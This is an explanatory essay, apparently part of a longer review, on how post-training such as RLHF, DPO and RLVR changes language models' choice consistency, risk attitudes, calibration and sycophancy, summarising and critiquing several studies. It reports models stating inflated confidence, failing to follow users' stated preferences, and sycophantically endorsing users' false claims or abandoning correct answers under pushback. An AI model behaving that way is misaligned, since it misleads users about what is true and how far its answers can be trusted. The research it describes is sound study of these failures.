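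Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 each and loaves cost $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. It could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for $8, so it must prefer the basket with more bread. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it spends another $10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. This time the basket with more bread would have cost $8, so the agent must prefer the one with more apples, and no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases.

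The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such contradictions are. To calculate it, we keep the purchases fixed and shrink the budgets on paper until the purchases no longer contradict each other. In this example, the contradiction disappears once each budget falls from $10 to $8, because each rejected basket would then have cost the whole budget. The index is therefore 0.8. The agent wasted the other 20%, since it could have bought the same food for $16 instead of $20 by buying each basket when the other prices applied.

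An index of 1 means that the choices contain no contradictions, but they may still be unwise. For example, an agent that spends all its money on bread, whatever the prices, scores 1.

### GPT with 100 points to spend

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, used this index to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods. The exchange rates changed from one decision to the next, and each set of 25 decisions produced one score.

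The team ran the test in four domains. The first offered two risky assets, the second money today and money in a month, the third money for the model and money for a stranger, and the fourth meat and tomatoes. The team collected 100 sets of decisions in each domain and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample. The table gives the average index. The last two columns show the results when the team presented the options differently.

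| Decision about | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT was slightly more consistent than people in every domain, and between 81 and 95 of its 100 sets contained no contradiction. The test is hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random contradicted themselves at least once.

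Chen and colleagues normally gave GPT prices in the form "1 point = X units". When they wrote them as "Y points = 1 unit" instead, GPT could buy exactly the same things, but its consistency scores fell in all four domains. The scores also fell when GPT had to pick from 11 fixed options. People became less consistent too, but the changes affected GPT more.

The team's estimates of GPT's tastes may help explain why. The team fitted a utility function to the choices in each domain, with one number for the weight on each good and another for how strongly the model responded to prices. For GPT, both numbers were nearly the same in all four domains. By these estimates, when one good cost half as much as the other, GPT put roughly two-thirds of its points on the cheaper one, whether that was tomatoes or money for a stranger. People's tastes varied much more between domains. By the same estimates,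 a typical person would keep about three-quarters of the points even when giving cost half as much as keeping.

It would be odd for anyone to have the same taste for risk, patience, generosity and meat. I think GPT more likely used one rule everywhere to turn exchange rates into an allocation. Such a rule would score close to 1 on consistency, but it could easily fail when the exchange rates were presented in a different form.

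Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have split its points evenly when the prices looked unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always puts 50 points on each good is perfectly consistent. Poor arithmetic is another possible cause, since the model has to multiply to calculate how much it will get when the price is written as "1 point = X units" but divide when it is written as "Y points = 1 unit".

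A single index can't distinguish bad arithmetic from unstable preferences. STEER, the benchmark by Raman and colleagues, is more useful for this because it scores each element of rationality separately. A model that passes on transitivity but fails on division would probably benefit more from a calculator than from any change to its preferences.

Chen and colleagues' results don't show what RLHF contributed, because the team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had been trained with RLHF, but no base model or pre-RLHF version.

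### Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) reports an experiment on risk that compares models before and after tuning. (Shumiao Ouyang is a finance researcher, not the Ouyang who led the work on InstructGPT.) The team tuned a version of Mistral 7B on a small set of questions with good and bad answers. About 60 questions concerned harmlessness, such as a request for instructions on making a bomb. Another 60 or so concerned helpfulness, such as how to download a file from a terminal, and the rest concerned honesty, such as why the sky is blue. The team trained one model on each group and a fourth on all three.

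They then asked each model 100 times how much of $10 it would invest, with a 50% chance of doubling the amount invested and a 50% chance of losing it. In a further test, they first told the model that it was risk-loving or risk-averse. The table gives the average investment.

| Model | No instruction | Told to be risk-loving | Told to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | $6.98 | $6.16 | $5.52 |
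| Harmless | $5.00 | $5.20 | $0.37 |
| Helpful | $4.98 | $5.31 | $1.82 |
| Honest | $4.62 | $4.96 | $1.94 |
| All three | $1.82 | $0.99 | $0.65 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models risk-averse and that this is hard to reverse with a prompt. The model trained on all three groups fits that description well. It invested about a quarter as much as the original, and 98% of its self-descriptions were risk-averse, while most of the original's were risk-loving.

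The other three models fit less well. They invested about half of their money and usually described themselves as risk-neutral. The harmless model invested exactly $5 every time. The bet gains nothing on average, so someone who dislikes risk would invest nothing. The $5 therefore looks more like a safe-sounding middle answer than a dislike of risk. With $100 or $500 to invest, these three models invested only slightly less than the original model, and the differences were not statistically significant.

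Only the combined training produced the strong effect. That training set was about three times as large as each of the others, and the team didn't train a model on, say, 180 questions about honesty alone. The caution may therefore come from more training rather than from combining three values. The paper also reports only one tuned model of each kind, which is weak evidence given how much the random seed mattered in the experiments by Itzhak and colleagues.

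The tuning method matters most for the question about RLHF. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, a later version of the same research, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) say they used supervised fine-tuning, which they describe as the first stage of RLHF. One explanation in the 2024 version is that the reward function used in alignment may favour safe actions, but supervised fine-tuning has no reward function.

The starting model wasn't a true base model either. OpenPipe, whose platform the team used, had already modified it, and it sometimes declined to describe its attitude to risk. The experiment is best read as a test of how a little extra supervised training affects a model that could already answer questions.

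The 2025 version extends the experiment to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It estimates that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one Mistral model. But all five models had already had at least instruction tuning, so the estimate applies to further training of existing assistants, not to the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

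### Caution, underinvestment or not doing as told

The 2024 paper warns that aligned models could cause severe underinvestment, but its main bet can't show this. A model that invests all $10 ends up with either $20 or nothing. That averages $10, the same as keeping the money, so the model that invested $1.82 gave up no average return. If the instructions had been to make as much money as possible on average, every amount from $0 to $10 would have been equally good.

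The 2025 version uses a better bet for this purpose. The model loses its stake with a 67% chance and wins two and a half times its stake with a 33% chance. Each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average:

0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = $0.155

A model that invested nothing would give up an average gain of $1.55 on its $10. Even that choice would be a mistake only if the user cared about the average gain and not about the two-in-three chance of losing. Ouyang and colleagues write in this version that there is no right or wrong in being risk-seeking or risk-averse.

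A more realistic test in the 2024 paper had the models divide money between an American share index and Treasury notes for one month. Given returns since 2000, the original model put 50% in shares and the model with all three kinds of training put 35%. That caution could cost an investor money over many years, since shares have usually returned more than Treasury notes. When shown average returns from recessions only, the original model put 43% in shares and the fully tuned model put 4%. The paper presents this as especially strong risk aversion. But American shares lost money on average in the recessions of that period, so the figures probably favoured Treasury notes. If so, an investor who cared only about average returns would have bought no shares, and the fully tuned model made the better choice.

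The team also had the models predict from earnings calls whether each company would raise its capital spending. They scored answers from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model averaged 0.124 and the fully tuned model averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues call the second figure excessively cautious. However, they scored both "no change" and "no information is provided" as zero, so a model that kept replying that the text contained no answer would get the same score as one that expected companies to hold back. The task also tests forecasts of company spending rather than decisions to invest.

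The models with one kind of training also made lower forecasts than the original, but their forecasts were more closely related to what companies later spent. If the original was too optimistic, the shift towards caution made it more accurate. A shift in one direction can improve a model or introduce a new error, depending on where the model began.

The model's responses to instructions about risk are the clearest evidence of an actual fault. A risk-loving person would invest all $10 in a bet that is fair on average. The fully tuned model, when told to be risk-loving, invested 99 cents, less than it had invested with no instruction. Whether or not caution is reasonable in general, this is a failure of instrumental rationality because the model did not act on the preference the user had stated.

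But the original model hardly followed the instructions either, investing only 64 cents more when told to love risk than when told to avoid it. The harmless model invested $4.83 more, the helpful model $3.49 more and the honest model $3.02 more. Training on one group of questions seems to have made the model better at adopting a requested attitude, at least at these stakes. With $500 to invest, the helpful model invested $476 when told to love risk, compared with the original's $260. This complicates the paper's claim that alignment leaves a lasting aversion to risk that a prompt can't easily override.

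It is also unclear how stable these attitudes are. Before the tuning experiment, the team gave the same bet to 30 models and found that their rankings from cautious to daring were fairly similar whether the stake was $10, $100 or $500. Individual models could still behave strangely. Llama 2 70B Chat invested 7% of its money when it had $10, 50% when it had $100 and about 1% when it had $500. It is hard to think of a single attitude to risk that would explain all three. (The team filled in refusals with a model's average answer, and this model often refused to discuss its attitude to risk, so some of these averages may rest on few real answers.)

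### Twelve assistants choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured both risk attitudes and consistency in the same twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4. The models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary. They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

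For the seven open models, the researchers could read the model's preference directly from the scores it computes for each possible next token. They repeated the question many times to estimate the preferences of most of the closed models. They then fitted this formula to the choices:

value = μ − a · (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and a is the model's aversion to risk. (The paper writes β for a, which is unrelated to the reliability of a rater.) If a is zero, the model's choices depend only on the expected return. If a is positive, the model gives up some expected return to avoid risk.

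All twelve models were risk-averse, with values of a from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. If one portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 9% and 30%, the formula gives them values of 4.6 and 6.0 for Qwen, which would choose the riskier one. For Ministral, the values are 3.6 and −2.2, so it would choose the safer one. Two people who asked these assistants the same question could end up with very different investments without knowing why.

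The models did well on the basic tests of consistency. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model was more likely to choose it. This is a lenient test, since a model would pass by choosing the better portfolio 51% of the time. Most models also ranked portfolios transitively. When they preferred A to B and B to C, eleven of the twelve models preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86% of the time.

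The models did much worse when the presentation changed. Buchanan and Foster offered them two identical portfolios, labelled A and B. A model whose choice depended only on the contents would pick each label half the time. GPT-4o picked the same label more than 99% of the time, and most of the others favored one label nearly as strongly. Buchanan and Foster note that no money is at stake when the options are identical, but to keep this bias from distorting their other results, they asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Someone who asks an assistant only once doesn't get that correction.

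Another test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two on return and on risk. The independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that this should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The decoys that Itzhak and colleagues used were similar, but were worse than only one of the other options. The index for this test is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three, which would turn an even choice into 75 to 25. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.30 and Gemma 4 0.12.

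A change of this size often makes no practical difference. If a model prefers one portfolio by 999 to 1, cutting those odds to 333 to 1 still leaves its choice almost certain. The added portfolio matters when the model is nearly indifferent between the first two, but then either choice is about equally good by the model's own standards. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't.

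A high score on this test can be a sign of indifference, as DaVinci's low bias scores were, because a model that hardly responds to anything will hardly respond to an irrelevant option. Llama 3.1 8B had the best test score, 0.92, but its choices depended least on the portfolios. A given difference in value moved its scores only about a fortieth as much as it moved those of Gemma 4, which did worst on the test. Across the seven open models, test scores fall almost steadily as models respond more strongly to return and risk.

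All twelve models had been through post-training, so "innate" in the paper's title can't mean that the preferences were there before tuning. The study doesn't show whether base models are less risk-averse or more easily swayed by a third option. Its method would suit base models well, because reading the scores for A and B doesn't require a model to write a sensible reply. Running the same menus on the published checkpoints of a model such as Olmo 3 would show which training step changes risk attitudes and which, if any, changes consistency.

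The results might also differ for models that reason before they answer. Liu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning brought models' predictions of people's lottery choices much closer to expected value, and it could have the same effect on models' own choices.

In a final experiment, Buchanan and Foster showed that a model can be trained to have a chosen attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards two targets, one almost indifferent to risk (a = 0.0001) and one clearly averse to it (a = 0.0045), and report that its choices closely matched both. They trained on the probabilities that the formula implied and used no human comparisons. The result makes the caution in the Mistral experiment seem less like an unavoidable effect of alignment. A developer who wanted a harmless assistant with a moderate attitude to risk could probably train for both.

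### How consistent raters could train an inconsistent model

None of these experiments tests RLHF itself, so we can only reason about its possible effects. If all raters disliked risk to the same degree, their comparisons would teach the model cautious but consistent preferences. Real raters disagree, and combining their preferences can create contradictions that no single rater has, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

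Suppose three raters judge investment advice. The first ranks shares above bonds and bonds above gold. The second ranks bonds above gold and gold above shares, and the third ranks gold above shares and shares above bonds. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer shares to bonds, two prefer bonds to gold, and two prefer gold to shares.

If a user asks in a single prompt which of the three is best, the reward model has to give each answer one score, and these comparisons would make the scores equal. But users may ask about two investments at a time, and each question is then a separate prompt with its own scores. With β = 1 and η = 3, a model that was evenly split on all three questions before ideal RLHF would afterwards recommend shares over bonds, bonds over gold and gold over shares, each 89% of the time. A broker could exploit this cycle with the money pump.

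Whether this happens in practice depends on how raters disagree. If they differ only in how much risk they will accept, and the portfolios differ only in risk and return, majority preferences will seldom form a cycle, because most people's rankings will follow the same scale from safe to risky. That may be one reason Buchanan and Foster found so few cycles. Choices that involve several unrelated qualities, such as cost, ethics and convenience, give raters more ways to disagree, so a transitivity test on those choices would be harder for a tuned model to pass.

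## What happens to a model's confidence

Suppose a bet pays $100 if an answer is right and costs $400 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the bet gains $50 on average. If the chance is 70%, it loses $50. A model that is right 70% of the time but puts the chance at 90% will therefore take a bet it should refuse.

People who use an assistant have to decide whether to check its answers. RLHF could make a model more accurate and still make these decisions worse if the model's confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

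### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (n/N) · |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%, and gets three right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

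If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 60%, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped anyone choose which answers to check. A second measure, the AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, a choice they rarely justify. ECE scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

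Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its answer, such as the token "B" after a multiple-choice question, or by asking the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. Most users see only what the model writes. Training can change one kind of confidence without changing the other.

### How reward sharpens probabilities

The best-known evidence that RLHF damages calibration is a pair of charts in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 for the post-trained model. These figures cover all four options, including those the model gave almost no probability, so the gap was probably wider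 for the answers it chose.

Training for reward can make a model overconfident even when the reward model favours the right answer. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% on a set of similar questions, and A is right on 70% of them. If the reward model scores A one point higher than the alternative, ideal RLHF raises the probability of A to 86% with η = 1 and to 98% with η = 3. A is still the model's preferred answer and is still right 70% of the time, so only the confidence has changed. This happens because training rewards the model for giving the higher-scoring answer more often and doesn't reward it for matching its probabilities to its accuracy.

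In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had already found that one of Anthropic's RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated. Simply setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate tests. The temperature is a number that divides the model's scores for possible tokens before the model turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At 2.5, for example, a choice between 89% and 11% becomes one between 70% and 30%.

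Under the formula for ideal RLHF, if an answer's reward rises linearly with the logarithm of its original probability, RLHF has exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature by a single amount should then restore the original probabilities on every question. The success of the repair suggests that RLHF had mostly made this model surer of answers it already favoured.

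If RLHF changes which answer a model ranks first, adjusting the temperature can't change it back. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer 70% of the time and a tempting fallacy 30%, and raters prefer the fallacy by 2 points. With η = 1, ideal RLHF raises the fallacy to 76%. A temperature of 2.5 lowers it only to 61%, so the fallacy is still the more likely answer. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature adjustment could not correct.

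Later methods for correcting a model's confidence are more flexible. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for each token, because the amount by which RLHF shifts calibration varies. They report calibration improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to correct the confidence of the post-trained one. According to the paper's ethics statement, better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

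### Which training step does the damage

OpenAI's calibration charts, like its exam scores, can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested the steps separately on LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta. It measured the ECE when the model continued ordinary text, recalled facts from Wikipedia and answered MMLU questions.

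Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and longer tuning made it worse still. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model. Conversations written by volunteers did less harm, possibly because they were more varied. Subsequent RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model did not significantly increase its calibration error any further.

If this result holds generally, much of the miscalibration that people blame on RLHF comes from the training step before it. The usual comparison between a base model and a chatbot would then be a poor way to measure the effect of human feedback, as it is for some of the choice biases.

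But the RLHF in this experiment was mild. To save computing power, Zhu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. This had greatly reduced the harm from instruction tuning in their own tests, and it may have protected the model during RLHF too. They also tested RLHF on just one model, using answers ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. It compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B on identical data. Supervised training produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

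These two results can both be right, because the supervised training taught different things. Alpaca teaches a model how to reply to requests in general. The newer study used labelled answers to short questions, which can teach a model how likely each answer is to be right. If A is the right label for 70% of the questions that a model can't distinguish, the model gets the best training score by giving A a probability of 70%.

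DPO treats the same 70% differently. A 70 to 30 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. The study set the drift penalty at 0.05, or η = 20, and ideal DPO would then multiply the odds of A by more than 20 million. Real training stops far short of this, but it pushes in that direction. The study always used the labelled answer as the preferred one, so the overconfidence can't have come from raters who liked the wrong answers.

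### Reward models that favour confident answers

After RLHF, a model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama-70B, a large open model. It also found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 stated when asked was generally better calibrated, after a temperature adjustment, than the models' probabilities. The expected calibration error was often lower by more than half.

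Training can also distort a model's stated confidence, because the reward model scores the words that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. Plain answers scored 4.03, answers with an expression of certainty 0.82 and answers with an expression of doubt −1.86. With β = 1, these scores imply that raters would prefer the plain answer to the doubtful one more than 99% of the time. The reward model didn't favour expressions of certainty over plain answers, but training on its scores would remove nearly all hedging. Raising the temperature doesn't bring the hedges back, as the study's models still preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt even at the maximum setting.

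In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether reward models favour confidence regardless of answer quality. They first asked two instruction-tuned models and their preference-tuned versions to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned models gave a range of ratings, while the preference-tuned versions gave mostly high ratings.

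The researchers then took pairs of answers from RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better answer higher. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating and attached a random rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence rating, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even if the answer was bad. When the worse answer had a high rating and the better answer had a low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

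Since the ratings were random, they carried no information about quality. But the experiment doesn't show that human raters share this preference. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models seldom contains explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models may have picked up the preference indirectly from confident prose.

The team proposed two changes to PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They made two copies of each preferred and rejected answer, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. They then trained the reward model to score the high-confidence copy higher for preferred answers and the low-confidence copy higher for rejected ones. The rest of RLHF ran as usual.

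The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and then adjusts the score:

reward = r + 2 · (r − average) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer with r = 3 receives 3.8 when the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 when it states 20%. An answer with r = 1 receives 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%.

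The table gives the ECE for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

| Test | Instruction-tuned | Ordinary RLHF | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
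| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced the error on every test. The average error fell from 0.41 after ordinary RLHF to 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C, and average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but for this model the error fell on four of the six tests. Accuracy explains the difference. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA, this puts average confidence at 92.6% before RLHF and 93.7% after, while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. The same sum gives higher confidence after RLHF on all six tests. So RLHF did raise the model's stated confidence, but on most tests it raised accuracy by more. (For Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, the error rose on five of the six tests,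 by less than 0.02 each time.)

The repairs also did little to make the model's confidence a better guide to which answers were wrong. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the ECE by about three-quarters but left the AUROC at 0.58, so it mostly lowered confidence for right and wrong answers alike. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model's stated confidence still averaged about 91%, although only 10% of its answers were right.

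PPO-C also has a design flaw. Its adjustment grows steadily with s, so a model earns most by stating 100% when it expects an above-average score and 0% when it expects a below-average one. Neither method requires an answer key, which makes them inexpensive, but both rely on preferences to judge quality. If raters find a fallacy convincing, both methods would teach the model to state it with more confidence.

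### Overconfidence without raters

Few companies have followed OpenAI's example of publishing calibration before and after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They say they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere. They want every benchmark score to come with a calibration score, which would be easy to add for most current benchmarks because these already mark answers right or wrong.

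They also point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. RLVR with a simple right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive to guess during training.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied the effect of RLVR on Qwen3-8B. They argue that a model trained only for correctness, with nothing to keep its probabilities spread out, ends up putting all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a model could split its probability among several correct responses and earn the same reward. But to earn full reward it must give wrong answers no probability, and it may then be just as certain when it gets new questions wrong.

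During training, the model's average token confidence on problems from a hard mathematics competition rose from about 88% to over 98%. The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Positive calibration error (PCE) is meant to count only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Qwen3-8B | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Token | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
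| After RLVR | Token | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Before RLVR | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| After RLVR | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

The claim that RLVR worsens overconfidence rests mainly on the rise in PCE for token confidence, from 0.312 to 0.362. The ECE for token confidence fell, and both measures fell for stated confidence. The PCE after RLVR is also larger than the ECE, which is impossible under the paper's formula because the PCE adds up only some of the gaps included in the ECE. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, those answers became more overconfident but made up a smaller share of the total.

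The drop in AUROC is clearer evidence of harm. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for token confidence and from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence, so after RLVR the model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

DCPO, the paper's remedy, trains the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, and then a confidence rating. DCPO trains the reasoning and answer only on whether the answer is correct. The rating earns more reward the closer it is to a target, which is a weighted average of that answer's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question. If six of the eight are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one.

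DCPO kept the accuracy gained from RLVR and reached an ECE of 0.128, about 71% lower than the original model's stated-confidence error. RLCR, an earlier method that adds a penalty for miscalibration to the ordinary reward, was nearly as well calibrated but less accurate. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258, which supports their view that the goals of accuracy and calibration interfere.

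DCPO's confidence targets are slightly inaccurate, however. A model that couldn't tell which of its eight attempts were correct would get the highest reward by stating 87.5% every time, when the true figure is 75%. The main tests also used only one model, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. DCPO has no target to train on when nobody can say whether an answer is right.

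### Better metacognition and worse calibration

These findings seem to conflict with *CogBench*, in which models with RLHF scored higher on metacognition. But that score can't detect general overconfidence, because it stretches the model's stated percentages to fill the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. After stretching, 99% counts as 1 and 95% as 0, so the model gets a perfect metacognition score. Its average confidence is still about 97%, which gives an ECE of 0.37. If offered the bet at the start of this section, the model would accept every time and lose $100 on average.

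A model could therefore become better at ranking its own answers while its confidence became less accurate. But the before-and-after results from Leng and colleagues give little sign that RLHF improves the ranking. When Llama3-8B answered directly, its AUROC fell slightly on five of the six tests after ordinary RLHF. The advantage in *CogBench* more likely came from better choices between the slot machines or from other differences between the models.

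## How training for approval produces agreement with the user

Sycophancy means endorsing what a user believes or wants to hear more than the evidence supports. If raters like answers that agree with the user, a model trained with RLHF should learn to agree. But in an early test in 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues attributed little of the sycophancy they found to RLHF.

In that test, a user described their background and opinions, then asked the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed this tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites the same research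 as evidence that sycophancy grows with model size.

Other early tests of base models gave mixed results. According to Yao and colleagues, a 2023 study found sycophancy in large versions of PaLM, a Google base model, and more of it after instruction tuning. In the same year, a writer known as nostalgebraist repeated part of Perez's test on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

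### Five assistants in 2023

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary conversations. The researchers gave four tasks to Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

In the first task, the assistant commented on an argument, a poem or a solution to a mathematics problem. Its comments on the same text became more positive when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when they said they disliked it.

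In the second, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake it had not made. The assistants also sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which does more harm than an unnecessary apology. They did this even after stating high confidence.

The third task tested whether a tentative suggestion from the user could change the model's answer. When users suggested a wrong answer but added that they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

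For the last task, the team wrote user requests to analyze 15 famous poems, each credited to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the user's mistake without correcting it, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

The tests show how common sycophancy was in the five assistants, all of which were trained partly with human feedback. They don't show what caused it, because they included no earlier versions of the assistants.

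### What raters reward

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these features.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. No single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

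Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later found a preference of similar strength in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claims in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma's team had sampled; Chatbot Arena, which holds votes from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, which holds choices by people in five countries.

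| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreement, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and point out that it often appears where agreement is appropriate. If a user makes a correct factual claim, the better answer usually agrees with it.

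The preference for agreement with false claims varied widely between the datasets. When the grader considered a moral or interpersonal claim invalid, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

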